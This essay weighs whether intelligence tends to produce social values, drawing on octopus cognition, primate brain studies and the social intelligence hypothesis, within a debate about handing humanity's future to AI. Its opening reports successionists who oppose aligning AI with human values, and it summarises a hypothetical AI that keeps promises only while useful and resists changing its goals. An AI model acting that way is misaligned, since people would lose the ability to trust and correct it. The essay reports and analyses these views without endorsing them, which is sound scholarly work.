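# Intelligent Solitary Animals and the Claim That Intelligence Brings Social Values

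## What does it mean to say that intelligent beings tend to become social, and how could an animal show otherwise?

According to the convergence claim, intelligent beings tend to come to value company, cooperation and the good of others for their own sake. Biologists call a trait convergent when it arises independently in many lineages because similar pressures favour it, as flight did in birds, bats and insects. If social values are convergent in that sense, a mind with no human ancestry might still come to care about others. Octopuses and bears seem to count against the claim because they are good at solving problems but live mostly alone. So do ants and bees, which cooperate very closely without being very intelligent.

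The evidence is mostly biological, but much of the recent interest comes from a debate about whether a future run by artificial intelligence (AI) systems could be good if nobody had copied human values into them. Sigal Samuel's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a subculture of "AI successionists", who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to align AI with human values, even if humans go extinct as a result. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) explains a milder position, called handover, in which humans survive but entrust the direction of their future to AI. Handover became a public quarrel on 25 November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a clash over it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, denied the same day that he wanted people to surrender their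 free will to AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

These positions depend on the convergence claim to different degrees. The claim is unnecessary for someone who would give power only to an AI already known to share human values. But anyone who would leave the AI's values alone needs a reason to expect those values to be worth having, and the convergence claim is one possible reason. John David Pressman, in *Varieties of doom*, and Beren Millidge have both made arguments of this kind.

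### What a good successor would need

*Should The Future Be Human?* (Scott Alexander, 2024) lists traits that would make an AI successor easier to accept. It starts with two scenarios. In the first, AIs are like humans but more intelligent. They live peacefully beside people for a while and then settle the galaxy, where they make art, argue about philosophy, split into political factions and remember their human ancestors fondly. In the second, a paperclip maximizer (a hypothetical AI whose only goal is making paperclips) kills everyone and converts the galaxy into paperclips. It has no consciousness or art, and it does science only when that helps it make more paperclips. Alexander expects something in between, which he would consider fine or catastrophic depending on which features of each scenario it had.

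Consciousness comes first on the list because its disappearance from the universe might be a total loss. Next is individuation, the existence of many distinct individuals rather than one undivided mind. Then come art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Alexander also considers whether humans and AIs might merge, which would blur the question, but thinks that by default they will not. The last item concerns conduct. If an alien fleet were coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources, Alexander would side with the humans, even though the aliens might well be conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. By the same reasoning, he would be most willing to accept an AI successor that did not replace humanity by force.

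Friendship, fairness and concern for others do not appear on this list. The closest item is a worry that many AI copies working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation. Yet several of the items depend on social life. Alexander suggests that art and music may come mostly from signalling drives, roughly the urge to show others what one is worth, so a mind with no audience might have no art. The ban on force concerns how the successor treats beings outside its own society, and a civilisation full of warm friendships among AIs could still break it. Alexander says the AIs he would be comfortable with "won't appear by default". A believer in convergence is more hopeful that social values, at least, would.

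Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* covers a different idea with a similar name. It examines whether most people with power, in reasonably good conditions, would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be moved to pursue it. Those people are human and already have social values, so facts about octopuses don't affect the answer.

### The terms, with an animal for each

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, solve new problems and adjust behaviour flexibly. In a well-known example, a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Brain size is only a rough guide to this ability, since crows have small brains.

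A solitary animal lives and forages mostly alone. Adult male orangutans live this way, but other orangutans hear their long calls through the forest and react to them, so a solitary animal can still have regular dealings with others of its species. An asocial animal has few such dealings beyond mating, fighting and, in some species, rearing young. The Syrian hamster comes close to this, since each adult in the wild keeps a burrow to itself. A clever animal that forages alone but knows all its neighbours is a much weaker exception to the claim that intelligent beings tend to become social than a clever animal that avoids them.

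An animal has a final value when it wants something for its own sake, and an instrumental value when it wants something only as a means to something else. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this distinction to curiosity, with examples including a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the trash. If the raccoon would keep fiddling with containers it knew to be empty, finding out what is inside looks like a final value. A grouper that holds still while a cleaner wrasse picks parasites off its skin probably values the wrasse only instrumentally, since the grouper benefits from losing the parasites and nothing in its behaviour requires it to care how the wrasse fares.

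Social values are final values that concern others, such as company, friendship, fairness and others' welfare. A dog that is fed and safe but pines when its companion goes away seems to want company for its own sake, but an observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer the want. The same difficulty affects almost every animal in this debate. A vampire bat that shares blood with a hungry neighbour may want the neighbour to be fed, or it may have a disposition to share that benefits the bat because neighbours return the favour, and its behaviour would look the same in either case.

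### Four steps from intelligence to concern for strangers

"Intelligent beings tend to become social" compresses a chain of four steps:

1. Intelligence leads to group life.
2. Group life leads to cooperation.
3. Cooperation comes to be valued for its own sake.
4. That concern reaches outsiders.

An intelligent solitary animal is evidence against the claim that intelligence leads to group life. However, the causation could run the other way. If living in groups made some animals intelligent, but intelligence never made any animal live in a group, most intelligent animals would still be social, and a survey of species would match what the convergence claim predicts. But a mind that became intelligent by another route, such as engineering, would then have no reason to become social in the process.

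Groups can also exist with very little cooperation. A wildebeest is safer in a herd than alone, partly because an attacking lion can take only one animal. The wildebeest don't have to help each other to get this benefit.

Philosophical disagreement is sharpest over the step from cooperating to valuing cooperation. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* collects several arguments that smart AIs would be kind and rejects them all. One is that a smart enough mind would truly understand the pain of others and would therefore care about it. Another is that AIs would value fairness because lying and cheating would give them a bad reputation and lose them chances to trade. The counterexample is curiosity. Any capable mind has to investigate things it does not understand, and humans do so because they enjoy it. But a mind could also do so without enjoyment, by estimating how useful a piece of information is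 likely to be, learning from past cases that odd noises and discoloured patches of ground are sometimes worth checking, and setting aside time for them. Similarly, a chess player can protect pawns to help win the game without being fond of them. The chapter extends the point to friendship, among other things. Applied to reputation, it means that an AI could keep its promises only for as long as doing so was useful to it.

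This is a good argument against the idea that cooperation *must* become a final value, but a weaker one against the idea that it tends to. The same chapter grants that useful strategies got mixed into what humans want for its own sake, and that the same may happen in large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. So this has happened at least once, and the open question is how often the processes that build minds produce this result. The chapter also argues that an existing AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes would refuse to become a lover of happiness, even if it correctly foresaw that it would be glad of the change afterwards, because the change would mean fewer cubes. Animals have no bearing on that argument, because no animal chooses its basic wants after reflection, but they can show which wants evolution tends to install. Even then, their behaviour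 can mislead. A worker bee that gives up her own reproduction for the colony is altruistic in the biologist's sense whatever her motive, so her sacrifice doesn't show that she wants another's good for its own sake.

Caring about companions does not imply caring about outsiders. Male chimpanzees cooperate closely when they patrol the edges of their territory, and on some patrols they kill chimpanzees from neighbouring groups. Alexander's alien fleet is a similar case, since its members might treat one another admirably without caring about outsiders. For anyone wondering about life under an AI successor, whether concern extends to outsiders matters most, because humans would be the outsiders.

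The longer a chain like this is, the less likely it is to hold. As an illustration, if each of the four steps held 80 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). A being might also skip a step. Alexander notes that developers already run AI models as millions of copies. An AI may therefore have company without its intelligence having led it there. An octopus that breaks the chain at the first step does not test the later ones.

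### How much one clever loner can refute

Some versions of the convergence claim are much stronger than others, so the same octopus can be a counterexample to one version but irrelevant to another.

The strongest version of the claim is that every intelligent being comes to have social values. One species that was plainly intelligent and plainly lacked such values would refute it. A clever solitary species comes close to refuting it, but a defender can still answer that the animal is not intelligent enough to count, or that living alone does not prove it lacks social values. A female bear, for example, forages alone but will fight to protect her cubs. Few careful writers would insist on this version, though, so refuting it achieves little.

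A strong tendency is harder to disprove. If one person thinks that 95 per cent of intelligent lineages become social and another thinks it is an even chance, a single solitary lineage, considered alone, is ten times as probable on the second view as on the first. But if seven of eight lineages are social and one is solitary, the probability of that pattern is 0.95⁷ × 0.05, or about 0.035, on the first view and 0.5⁸, or about 0.004, on the second. The evidence then favours the strong tendency by roughly nine to one, despite the exception. If two of the eight are solitary, the evidence favours the even-chance view by about two to one.

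These numbers are invented, but they show why naming one striking animal is not enough. We also have to count the clever social lineages, and the lineages we count must have evolved separately. The eight living species of bear, for example, are closer to one observation than eight if they all inherited their solitary habits from a common ancestor.

A more cautious defender might say that intelligence brings social values only under certain conditions, for example where the young need years of care, or where prey is too big for one animal to bring down. A clever solitary animal is then a counterexample only if those conditions held in its case. If they did not, its solitary life is what the claim predicts. This version is more plausible, but harder to apply to AI, because one must first show that AI meets the conditions. A defender who adds a new condition after each apparent counterexample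 also makes the claim untestable, so defenders have to state the conditions before they look at the animals.

In the remaining version of the claim, the tendency begins only above some level of intelligence, perhaps the human level. Solitary animals below that level, such as bears and octopuses, cannot refute it. Other animals can hardly support it either, since humans are the only living species known to have evolved to that level, and one species does not establish a tendency. Solitary species still matter indirectly, because if no solitary lineage could evolve to that level, every evolved being above it would be social. That would be a fact about how such intelligence evolves, though, and might not hold for a mind that somebody built.

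### Double dissociation

Together, the clever solitary animal and the unintelligent cooperative one form the kind of argument that neuropsychologists call double dissociation. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces the definition to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 described two patients with damage in different parts of the brain. The first does normally on one task and badly on another, and the second does the reverse.

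The standard illustration comes from memory research. After surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain, the patient HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory. His short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. Most researchers then thought that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so damage to the later stage could leave the earlier one intact. Their model ruled out the opposite case, in which a patient with impaired short-term memory could still form long-term memories normally. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described KF, who had a severe head injury and could recall only the first of two digits he heard, yet learned new material for the long term at a normal rate. By his own account, Shallice first told Warrington that this was theoretically impossible. Together,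 the two cases shifted opinion towards a model in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through short-term memory.

This took both patients, because a dissociation in one direction often has a more ordinary explanation. Rare words are harder to read, so someone who can read common words but not rare ones need not have lost a special system for rare words.

For a similar reason, the animal version needs both unintelligent cooperators and intelligent loners to show that neither intelligence nor cooperation requires the other. Ants and bees show that animals can cooperate without being intelligent. But without an intelligent loner such as the octopus, intelligence might still bring social life with it every time.

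Only an intelligent solitary animal directly contradicts the convergence claim, which says that intelligent beings tend to become social, not that social beings tend to become intelligent. Social insects weaken the claim indirectly. If animals can cooperate closely without much intelligence, then something else can produce cooperation, and it may also do so in apes and dolphins. In that case, the fact that apes cooperate is poor evidence that intelligence made them cooperative.

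Shallice found a problem with the original form of the argument that also applies to animals. Suppose one mental system serves two tasks. Performance on the first holds up under light damage but collapses under heavy damage, while performance on the second declines steadily. A lightly injured patient will do better on the first task and a heavily injured patient better on the second, so the tasks will seem to depend on separate systems, even though the second patient may be worse at both. According to Davies, the remedy is to compare the patients with each other on each task. Likewise, saying that an octopus is more clever than it is sociable proves nothing, because cleverness and sociability have no common scale. The argument requires evidence that an octopus is better than an ant at solving problems but worse at cooperating.

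Even if the comparison is sound, a double dissociation never proves that the mind has two separate components, according to Davies. It makes that the best available explanation, and a better one may turn up. Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, goes further and denies that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can reliably uncover cognitive structure at all. These objections mostly don't apply to the animal argument as long as its conclusion stays modest. If one intelligent species is not social, then intelligence does not require sociality, and no rival explanation can change that, provided the description of the species is right. But the objections apply fully if someone goes on to infer that evolution builds intelligence and sociality by unrelated processes, because two traits can appear separately and still share some of their causes.

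### Why separable traits can still go together

Two traits are statistically independent when knowing one does not help you guess the other. A double dissociation is far from enough to show this. It requires only that some intelligent animals are solitary and some less intelligent animals are social, and both kinds could be rare.

*Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) compared the ability to name objects with the ability to name actions in 157 patients with suspected language problems at a hospital in Rome. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.84, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. If they had been independent, about 79 patients should have scored above average on one and below average on the other. Only 20 did, 12 of them better with objects and 8 better with actions. Mismatches in both directions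 count as a double dissociation by the loose standard common in studies of single patients, but a patient's score on one test was still a very good guide to the score on the other. Under a strict standard, one standard deviation above average on one test and one below on the other, nine or ten mismatches would be expected by chance, but there were none.

Strict mismatches did appear where the link was weaker. Among 130 patients, the ability to understand sentences and the ability to repeat them had a correlation of 0.35. Three patients met the strict standard for a mismatch, two in one direction and one in the other, compared with about eight expected if the abilities were independent. These three are enough to show that neither ability requires the other, even though the two are correlated.

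The same could hold for animals. If eight in ten intelligent lineages were social, compared with two in ten of the rest, there would still be many intelligent solitary animals and many less intelligent social ones. A list of them would refute the version of the convergence claim that allows no exceptions, but it would be compatible with a strong tendency.

Bates and colleagues warn that unreliable tests lower the correlation between two abilities and produce false dissociations. Comparisons between species are very vulnerable to this problem. A species may look intelligent because one researcher found a task that suited its paws, or solitary because nobody had watched it at night. Even when both traits are measured well, an intelligent solitary species is surprising only to the extent that intelligence and social life usually go together across the animal kingdom, and only a broad comparison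 of species can establish whether they do.

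## Why do many biologists think intelligence and social life go together?

Biologists have made many such comparisons, usually to test the social intelligence hypothesis, the idea that the demands of group life drove the evolution of intelligence. If that is right, clever animals should mostly be social, which the convergence claim also predicts.

According to Byrne's *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (2018), most researchers before the 1980s thought that intelligence had evolved for physical problems, such as getting food and noticing danger, and that complex societies were a by-product of it. Alison Jolly had suggested the opposite in 1966. The lemurs she studied were highly social but seemed inept with objects, so she proposed that general intelligence might result from the complexity of social life.

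Ten years later, in *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) asked why apes seemed cleverer than their lives required. Apes reasoned impressively in laboratories, but Humphrey had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using all of that ability to solve a practical problem. Chimpanzees learn to fish for termites by trial and error or by copying others, and the gorillas that Humphrey watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little except eat, sleep and play. Natural selection shouldn't maintain burdensome abilities that an animal never needs. Humphrey saw a possible need while looking into a colleague's monkey cages, which held eight or nine animals each but almost no objects. An infant was pestering its mother, two adolescents were play-fighting, and a female was trying to sidle up to an old male while he groomed another monkey. The monkeys had only each other to explore and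 manipulate, and this seemed to give them plenty to do.

### Keeping track of allies and rivals

An animal's companions react to what it does, unlike a termite mound, which stays put while the animal works out what to do with it. Humphrey compared social life to chess, where a player has to think ahead through the possible replies to each move. Social opponents belong to the same breeding population, so any inherited gain in social skill raises the standard that the others have to meet. Humphrey called this an evolutionary ratchet, and expected it to stop only when intelligence became a burden, for instance because disputes took too long to settle. Socialising also takes time. An animal that spends all morning on it must be twice as productive in the afternoon, so complex societies should evolve only where knowledge and technique make work much more productive.

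Byrne gives examples of social maneuvering among monkeys. Old World monkeys groom unrelated animals that later help them in fights. If a high-ranking monkey attacks another monkey, the victim's family may retaliate against a lower-ranking relative of the attacker. A young monkey that wants an adult's food may scream, and his high-ranking mother then drives the adult away, leaving him the food. To do well, a monkey has to know about relationships it has no part in. The number of possible relationships rises quickly with group size, from 10 pairs in a group of five to 1,225 in a group of fifty.

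For the same reason, the hypothesis applies only to lasting groups whose members know each other as individuals. A winter flock of finches at a grain store may be large, but the birds have few relationships to track. Later versions of the idea emphasise manipulation, learning from others or cooperation. *Pair-bond strength is consistent and related to partner responsiveness* (2025) points out that handling social relationships well is important in all of them.

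Byrne argues that an animal can manage most of these skills with a good memory, sharp perception and quick learning, without working out what others are thinking. Group life may also improve animals' social skills without making them better at anything else. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 primates from six species and found this pattern.

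*An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) reports tests on wild Australian magpies living in 14 groups of three to twelve birds. The four tasks, none of which involved another bird, measured self-control, learning a cue, relearning after the rule changed, and memory for places. Birds in larger groups did better overall, and neither food intake nor body size explained the difference. Young birds were tested 100, 200 and 300 days after leaving the nest, and the link with group size emerged as they grew up, so group life was probably developing the abilities. Females that scored well also reproduced more successfully. This is some of the best evidence for the social intelligence hypothesis because it concerns what animals can do rather than the size of their brains.

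### Brains and group sizes

Comparing species is harder, since no accepted intelligence test suits a lemur and a gorilla equally well. Most researchers have used brain size instead. In the 1990s the psychologist Robin Dunbar found that primate species with larger average group sizes tended to have a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, which is important in flexible behaviour. This version of the idea is called the social brain hypothesis.

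The link between sociality and brain size depends partly on how one measures the brain. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 published analyses of primate brains. Sociality was consistently correlated with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, whereas diet was correlated with brain size relative to body size. Byrne thinks that absolute size is the better guide to intelligence, and that relative size mainly indicates how much of an animal's energy its brain uses.

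Shultz and Dunbar also looked at which behaviours occur together, using data on 129 primate species. One cluster contained innovation, tool use, social learning, deception, coalitions and policing. Paternal care, help with other animals' young and joint defence of a home range formed another. The social behaviours that accompany technical skill in primates therefore look more political than kind. This does not show that clever primates are less helpful, because the statistical method makes the clusters uncorrelated by design.

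### Apes, dolphins, elephants, parrots and crows

A link found only in primates might be peculiar to them, so the case for a general link rests on a few distantly related lineages that seem to have become intelligent separately and have rich social lives. Byrne lists the great apes, some crows and some parrots as animals that can represent what is going on in another's mind, with toothed whales (the group that includes dolphins) and elephants as possible additions. Chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins have little obvious in common except that they all live in fission–fusion societies, communities that split into parties whose membership keeps changing. Comparisons between close relatives sometimes support the link too. Ashton and colleagues cite the highly social pinyon jay, which does better than less social members of the crow family at inferring the order of a series and at relearning after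 a rule changes.

But intelligence and social complexity match only roughly across species. Several monkey species live in larger groups than any ape. Among crows and parrots, the largest lasting group is typically a pair, and the few birds that live in bigger groups seem to have smaller brains. Spider monkeys have fission–fusion societies but have shown no sign of understanding other minds, while gorillas usually live in stable groups and seem as capable as other great apes. Defenders have responded by changing the measure of social complexity from group size to fission–fusion life or the closeness of pair bonds. Each change is reasonable, but Byrne warns against fitting a hypothesis to facts already known. Someone could just as easily have predicted that understanding other minds would be most useful in close-knit groups. Apes differ most clearly from monkeys in their technical skill with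 food and tools.

Humphrey acknowledged that some animals might not fit the pattern. Technical knowledge seemed to be of little use in the open sea, so dolphins and whales were perhaps a "remarkable and unexplained exception". Orangutans might be more intelligent than expected from their social lives, and wolves less. Humphrey thought it was as easy to explain away such examples as to find supporting ones, because nobody had agreed on how to measure intelligence or social complexity.

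### What the general tests found

Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, gathered 584 results from 103 studies covering 17 orders of animals (large groupings such as the primates or the rodents). They found support for the hypothesis in comparisons between and within species, and in studies of how animals develop. The support was similar whether researchers measured brains or performance, and whether they tested animals in captivity or in the wild.

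This meta-analysis is the strongest general evidence for a link, and one species that doesn't fit can't overturn it. But its 584 results average nearly six per study, so they amount to far fewer than 584 independent tests, and they cover only the animals that people chose to study. Szabo and Ringler (2025), in *Does the Post‐Natal Social Environment Influence Cognitive Development in a Social Gecko?*, note that most of the research concerns mammals and birds, especially primates, rodents and perching birds. Speechley and colleagues found no significant difference between taxonomic groups, but this is only mildly reassuring because some groups have hardly any studies.

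*Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (Ma, Bose and colleagues, 2025) narrows this gap a little. It compared two populations of *Neolamprologus brevis*, a small fish that shelters in shells on the bed of Lake Tanganyika. At one site the shells lie in dense beds, and each fish had about six neighbours within half a metre. At the other, 14 kilometres away, shells are typically more than ten metres apart, and a fish usually had only its mate nearby. Underwater video showed nearly seven times as many social interactions in the crowded population, but no significant difference in feeding. At average body weight, the crowded fish had brains about 17 per cent larger. Their telencephalon, a forebrain region associated with social decisions, was also larger relative to the rest of the brain.

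The researchers measured 43 brains, 19 from the crowded population and 24 from the other. To explain why the brains differed, though, the study has only one comparison, between two places that may differ in other ways. Fish brains also change readily with experience, so the difference could have arisen within each fish's lifetime. And the result doesn't fit well with some of the bird evidence, which links large brains to long-term pair bonds. Here the fish living in pairs had the smaller brains, and the crowded fish formed no stable groups.

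### Is fruit a rival explanation?

The best-known challenge to the social brain hypothesis came from DeCasien, Williams and Higham in 2017. In their analysis, as Byrne summarises it, primates' brain size relative to their bodies correlated with eating fruit rather than leaves, but not with any measure of social complexity. Fruit is nutritious but scattered, so an animal that remembers where and when it ripens wastes less effort. Spider monkeys, which live largely on fruit, have larger brains for their size than howler monkeys, which eat widely available leaves.

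Shultz and Dunbar replied that the 2017 diet data disagreed with other published data and used inconsistent categories. They made a second, more interesting objection the following year. Dunbar and Shultz, in *Four errors and a fallacy*, argue that a link between diet and brain size can arise in at least three ways. Finding food may select for a larger brain. A larger brain may have evolved for some other reason and then turned out to be useful for finding food. Or a rich diet may be the price of the brain, because brain tissue uses so much energy that a species cannot enlarge it without eating better. In that last case, the causal chain is:

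> group size selects for brain size, and brain size can increase only if diet improves

Living in larger groups would then be the reason bigger brains evolved, and diet would have made them possible, so it would make little sense to ask which matters more.

Primates can protect themselves from predators by having large bodies or by living in large groups. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) uses 31 pairs of primate species and concludes that larger brains went with living in large groups, and that only species that ate more fruit could evolve significantly larger brains.

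This rebuts the claim that diet rules out a social cause, but it doesn't show that there was one. If brain size can correlate with fruit-eating because of a constraint, it can also correlate with group size for reasons other than selection for social skill. Dunbar and Shultz themselves count 18 possible causal arrangements of brain size, group size and diet, and correlations alone are not enough to distinguish all of them.

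Work from outside this dispute suggests that both foraging and social demands mattered in primates. Bouret, Paradis and colleagues (2024), in *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions*, measured 31 brains from 16 primate species. Species with larger brains tended to travel farther each day and live in denser populations, which they took as signs of foraging and social demands, respectively. They then repeated the analysis 16 times, leaving out a different species each time. The effect of travel lost statistical significance once and the effect of population density four times, so in a sample this small, a single species can determine whether an effect is significant.

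Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, also found that diet and sociality mattered for brain size among 83 primate species. Among 85 carnivore species, however, they found no support for the social brain hypothesis. Ecological factors, particularly home range size, predicted brain size instead.

### Large brains without much company

Group life does not seem to be the only route to a large brain, because some solitary animals have one too. Social life is not widespread among bears or in the group that includes weasels and raccoons, yet their brain size increased about as much as the dog family's. Ashton and colleagues cite the little owl, a non-social bird whose forebrain makes up one of the largest shares of the brain measured in any bird. The title of *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) gives its finding about octopuses and their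 relatives.

Reptiles contradict the idea more directly. Szabo and Ringler report that De Meester and colleagues found larger brains in solitary squamates (lizards, snakes and worm lizards) than in social ones. The overall trend is the opposite of the predicted one, which is a bigger problem than a few exceptions. A defender could reply that social reptiles lack the shifting alliances that make primate groups demanding, or that brain size is a poor guide to what a lizard can learn. Both replies are plausible, but very few studies have tested how social life affects reptile learning. Young White's skinks raised with their mother did better on a learning task than those raised without her, whereas tree skinks learned equally well whether they grew up alone or with a companion. Szabo and Ringler raised 20 tokay geckos, seven in isolation and the rest in family groups, and found effects on boldness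 and on how much individuals varied in learning, but these results don't show that growing up in a group makes geckos more intelligent.

Social life is probably one of several pressures that can favour intelligence. Byrne, who helped make the hypothesis famous, now thinks it can't be the complete explanation, partly because learning and problem-solving vary even among animals with no significant social life.

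### Why twenty species can be a single observation

If ten social species all had large brains and ten solitary species all had small ones, the probability of so perfect a match arising by chance would be 1 in 184,756, provided the species were independent. But if each group of ten inherited its traits from a single ancestor, as the bears may have done, the difference evolved only once. Any other difference between the two ancestors, such as diet or climate, would then match brain size just as well.

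Biologists commonly deal with this in two ways. One is to compare pairs of close relatives, as Dunbar did, since any difference within a pair must have arisen after the two species split. The other, which Chambers and colleagues used, is a regression that tests whether brain size and social life are still linked after accounting for the resemblance expected from shared ancestry, based on the species' family tree. A number called lambda sets the strength of that expected resemblance, from 0, where ancestry makes no difference, to 1, where resemblance fully follows the tree. Lambda was close to 1 in most of Chambers and colleagues' primate models, so treating primate species as independent data points would have been badly misleading.

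Statistical corrections cannot make up for a trait having evolved only a few times. Chambers and colleagues suggest that they may have found no effect of social life in carnivores because only a few kinds of carnivore are social. The problem is much worse for high intelligence, which has evolved so rarely that one can list the cases.

Suppose we accept apes, elephants, toothed whales, parrots and crows as highly intelligent, and call all five lineages social. Octopuses are the obvious candidate for a highly intelligent solitary lineage, and bears are a more doubtful one. We don't count orangutans separately because they probably inherited much of their intelligence from an ancestor they share with the other great apes, which may or may not have lived in groups. The last column gives the probability of seeing at least as many social lineages by chance, assuming that intelligence has nothing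 to do with social life and that each lineage has an even chance of being social.

| How we count | Social | Solitary | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out octopuses and bears | 5 | 0 | 3% |
| Add octopuses | 5 | 1 | 11% |
| Add octopuses and bears | 5 | 2 | 23% |
| Add both, and treat parrots and crows as one origin | 4 | 2 | 34% |

The evidence looks fairly strong in the first row and weak in the last only because we changed what we count as clever, social and separate. The even chance is also an assumption. If most large, long-lived animals are social whether or not they are clever, even five out of five would be unremarkable.

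A small number of cases can also hide a real tendency. If each intelligent lineage had a four in five chance of being social, a sample of six would have to be entirely social to pass the usual 5 per cent test against an even chance, and that would happen only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). An 80 per cent chance of detecting the tendency would require about sixteen separate origins of intelligence, and there may not be that many on Earth. Dolphins and elephants therefore give little support to the claim of convergence, and the octopus shows little more than that exceptions are possible.

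### Which way does the causation run?

Even a perfect correlation would not show which trait produced the other, and something else, such as a long childhood, might favour both. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, group life favours intelligence. The convergence claim depends on an effect in the other direction, which is closer to the older view that Jolly reversed. Evidence for the hypothesis therefore does not support the convergence claim, and may count against it, because the hypothesis explains the same pattern without it.

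In the main accounts, the animals did not need to be clever to start living together. Dunbar argues that primates formed large groups because of predators and then evolved larger brains. Among the Tanganyika fish, the supply of shells determines which fish have neighbours. The magpie results also fit this pattern, since the differences in ability appeared after the birds had spent time in their groups, although Ashton and colleagues suggest that intelligence and group living may each influence the other.

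Shultz and Dunbar's statistical models and Humphrey's ratchet are weak evidence that intelligence leads animals to live in groups, as the convergence claim requires. In the models, neocortex size predicted group size, but this shows only that the two are associated once other measurements are taken into account, not which changed first. If the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can handle, its size will predict group size even if the need for bigger groups drove its growth. In Humphrey's ratchet, intelligence does increase social complexity, because cleverer companions make a group more complicated to live in. But that step begins with animals that already live together, and it gives a solitary animal no reason to seek company. Better evidence would come from lineages that became clever while living alone and only afterwards began to live in groups.

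The hypothesis explains even less about values. Humphrey believed that social animals have sympathy, a tendency to identify with a partner and so adopt some of the partner's goals. But he saw sympathy as a restraint on the calculating intellect, and supposed that animals evolved it because it was useful in social life rather than reasoning their way to it. The intellectual skill itself is compatible with very different motives. Machiavelli advised princes to be friendly, generous and kind until it benefited them not to be, and Byrne thinks natural selection has favoured something similar in monkeys. The ultimate benefits are selfish, but "the proximate means may be altruistic, or not".

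## How intelligent are octopuses, and how solitary?

Octopuses are the best-known animals that seem to have become intelligent while living alone. Their intelligence evolved separately from that of vertebrates, with whom they last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago. Octopuses are cephalopods, a group of molluscs that includes squid and cuttlefish and is related to snails and clams. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them outside its central brain, according to *Cephalopod Behavior* (Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues, 2022). Cephalopods also have larger brains for their body weight than fishes and reptiles, according to *Cerebrotypes in Cephalopods* (Ponte, Taite and colleagues, 2021). But neuron counts don't show what an animal can learn, and most experiments on octopus learning have used only a few animals.

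### Puzzles, pictures and coconut shells

In *Pull or Push?*, Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016) gave seven wild-caught common octopuses a puzzle that changed each time they mastered it. Each octopus first learned to open an L-shaped container with a piece of shrimp inside. The researchers then put one leg of the L through a tight hole in a transparent partition, so the octopus had to lever the container around its corner before opening it. This is hard for an octopus because it usually grabs an object and pulls. The researchers next made the partition opaque, then turned the container upside down, and finally presented it in four orientations in random order.

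All seven octopuses passed every stage. Overall, they slowed down just after the partition became opaque and after the container was upside down, but they soon recovered. In the last stage they did about equally well with all four orientations, which suggests that they had learned a general way of getting the container through the hole rather than one fixed series of movements. Richter and colleagues also conclude that the octopuses did not rely on trial and error throughout, because their performance differed between tasks. That is less convincing, since an animal learning by trial and error might also slow down when the task changes. The octopuses also had plenty of practice, and one took 24 days to pass the first partition stage.

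Octopuses have done less well with pictures. In a reversal learning experiment, an animal learns to choose one of two shapes for food, and once it does so reliably, the experimenter rewards the other shape instead. If the animal makes fewer errors with each new reversal, it has learned something about the task beyond which shape currently earns food. Some older studies found that octopuses improved in this way, but others found that later reversals took longer. The experimenters often gave electric shocks for errors, and the octopuses may have been able to see the experimenters and pick up cues from them.

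In *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus*, Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017) avoided both problems by showing the shapes on a monitor, staying out of sight and using only food as a reward. One of their four octopuses made 305 errors before it mastered the first reversal, then 93, 90 and 28 on the next three. Another managed one reversal, and the other two managed none, although one of them had 1,463 trials. So at least one octopus could learn how the task worked, but it would be misleading to say that octopuses in general can.

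In the best-known case of octopus tool use, wild veined octopuses carry coconut shell halves, one nested inside the other, and put them back together as a shelter (Godfrey-Smith, Scheel and colleagues, *In the line of fire*, 2022). The shells are awkward to carry and give little protection on the way, so the octopus seems to be carrying them for later use. The evidence for play is weaker. In the 1990s Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson gave eight giant Pacific octopuses floating pill bottles. Two repeatedly blew the bottle away with a jet of water, and the current in the tank brought it back. This looks like play because they kept doing it even though the bottle contained no food, but the other six did nothing similar.

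Much of the octopus's popular reputation comes from anecdotes. Darwin described an octopus on the coast of Cape Verde that seemed to be watching him as he watched it. In 2016 newspapers around the world reported that an octopus called Inky had left its tank in a New Zealand aquarium and apparently reached the sea through a drainpipe. Nobody saw the escape, and an octopus that explores every gap it finds would sometimes get out without planning to. Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues warn that observers may misinterpret cephalopod behaviour by attributing human qualities to the animals.

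Octopuses meet the definition of intelligence used here, but it is much less clear how they rank against apes or crows. Tasks that suit an octopus's flexible arms rarely suit a crow's beak, and an octopus that fails a task may just have lost interest in it.

### A short life and no upbringing

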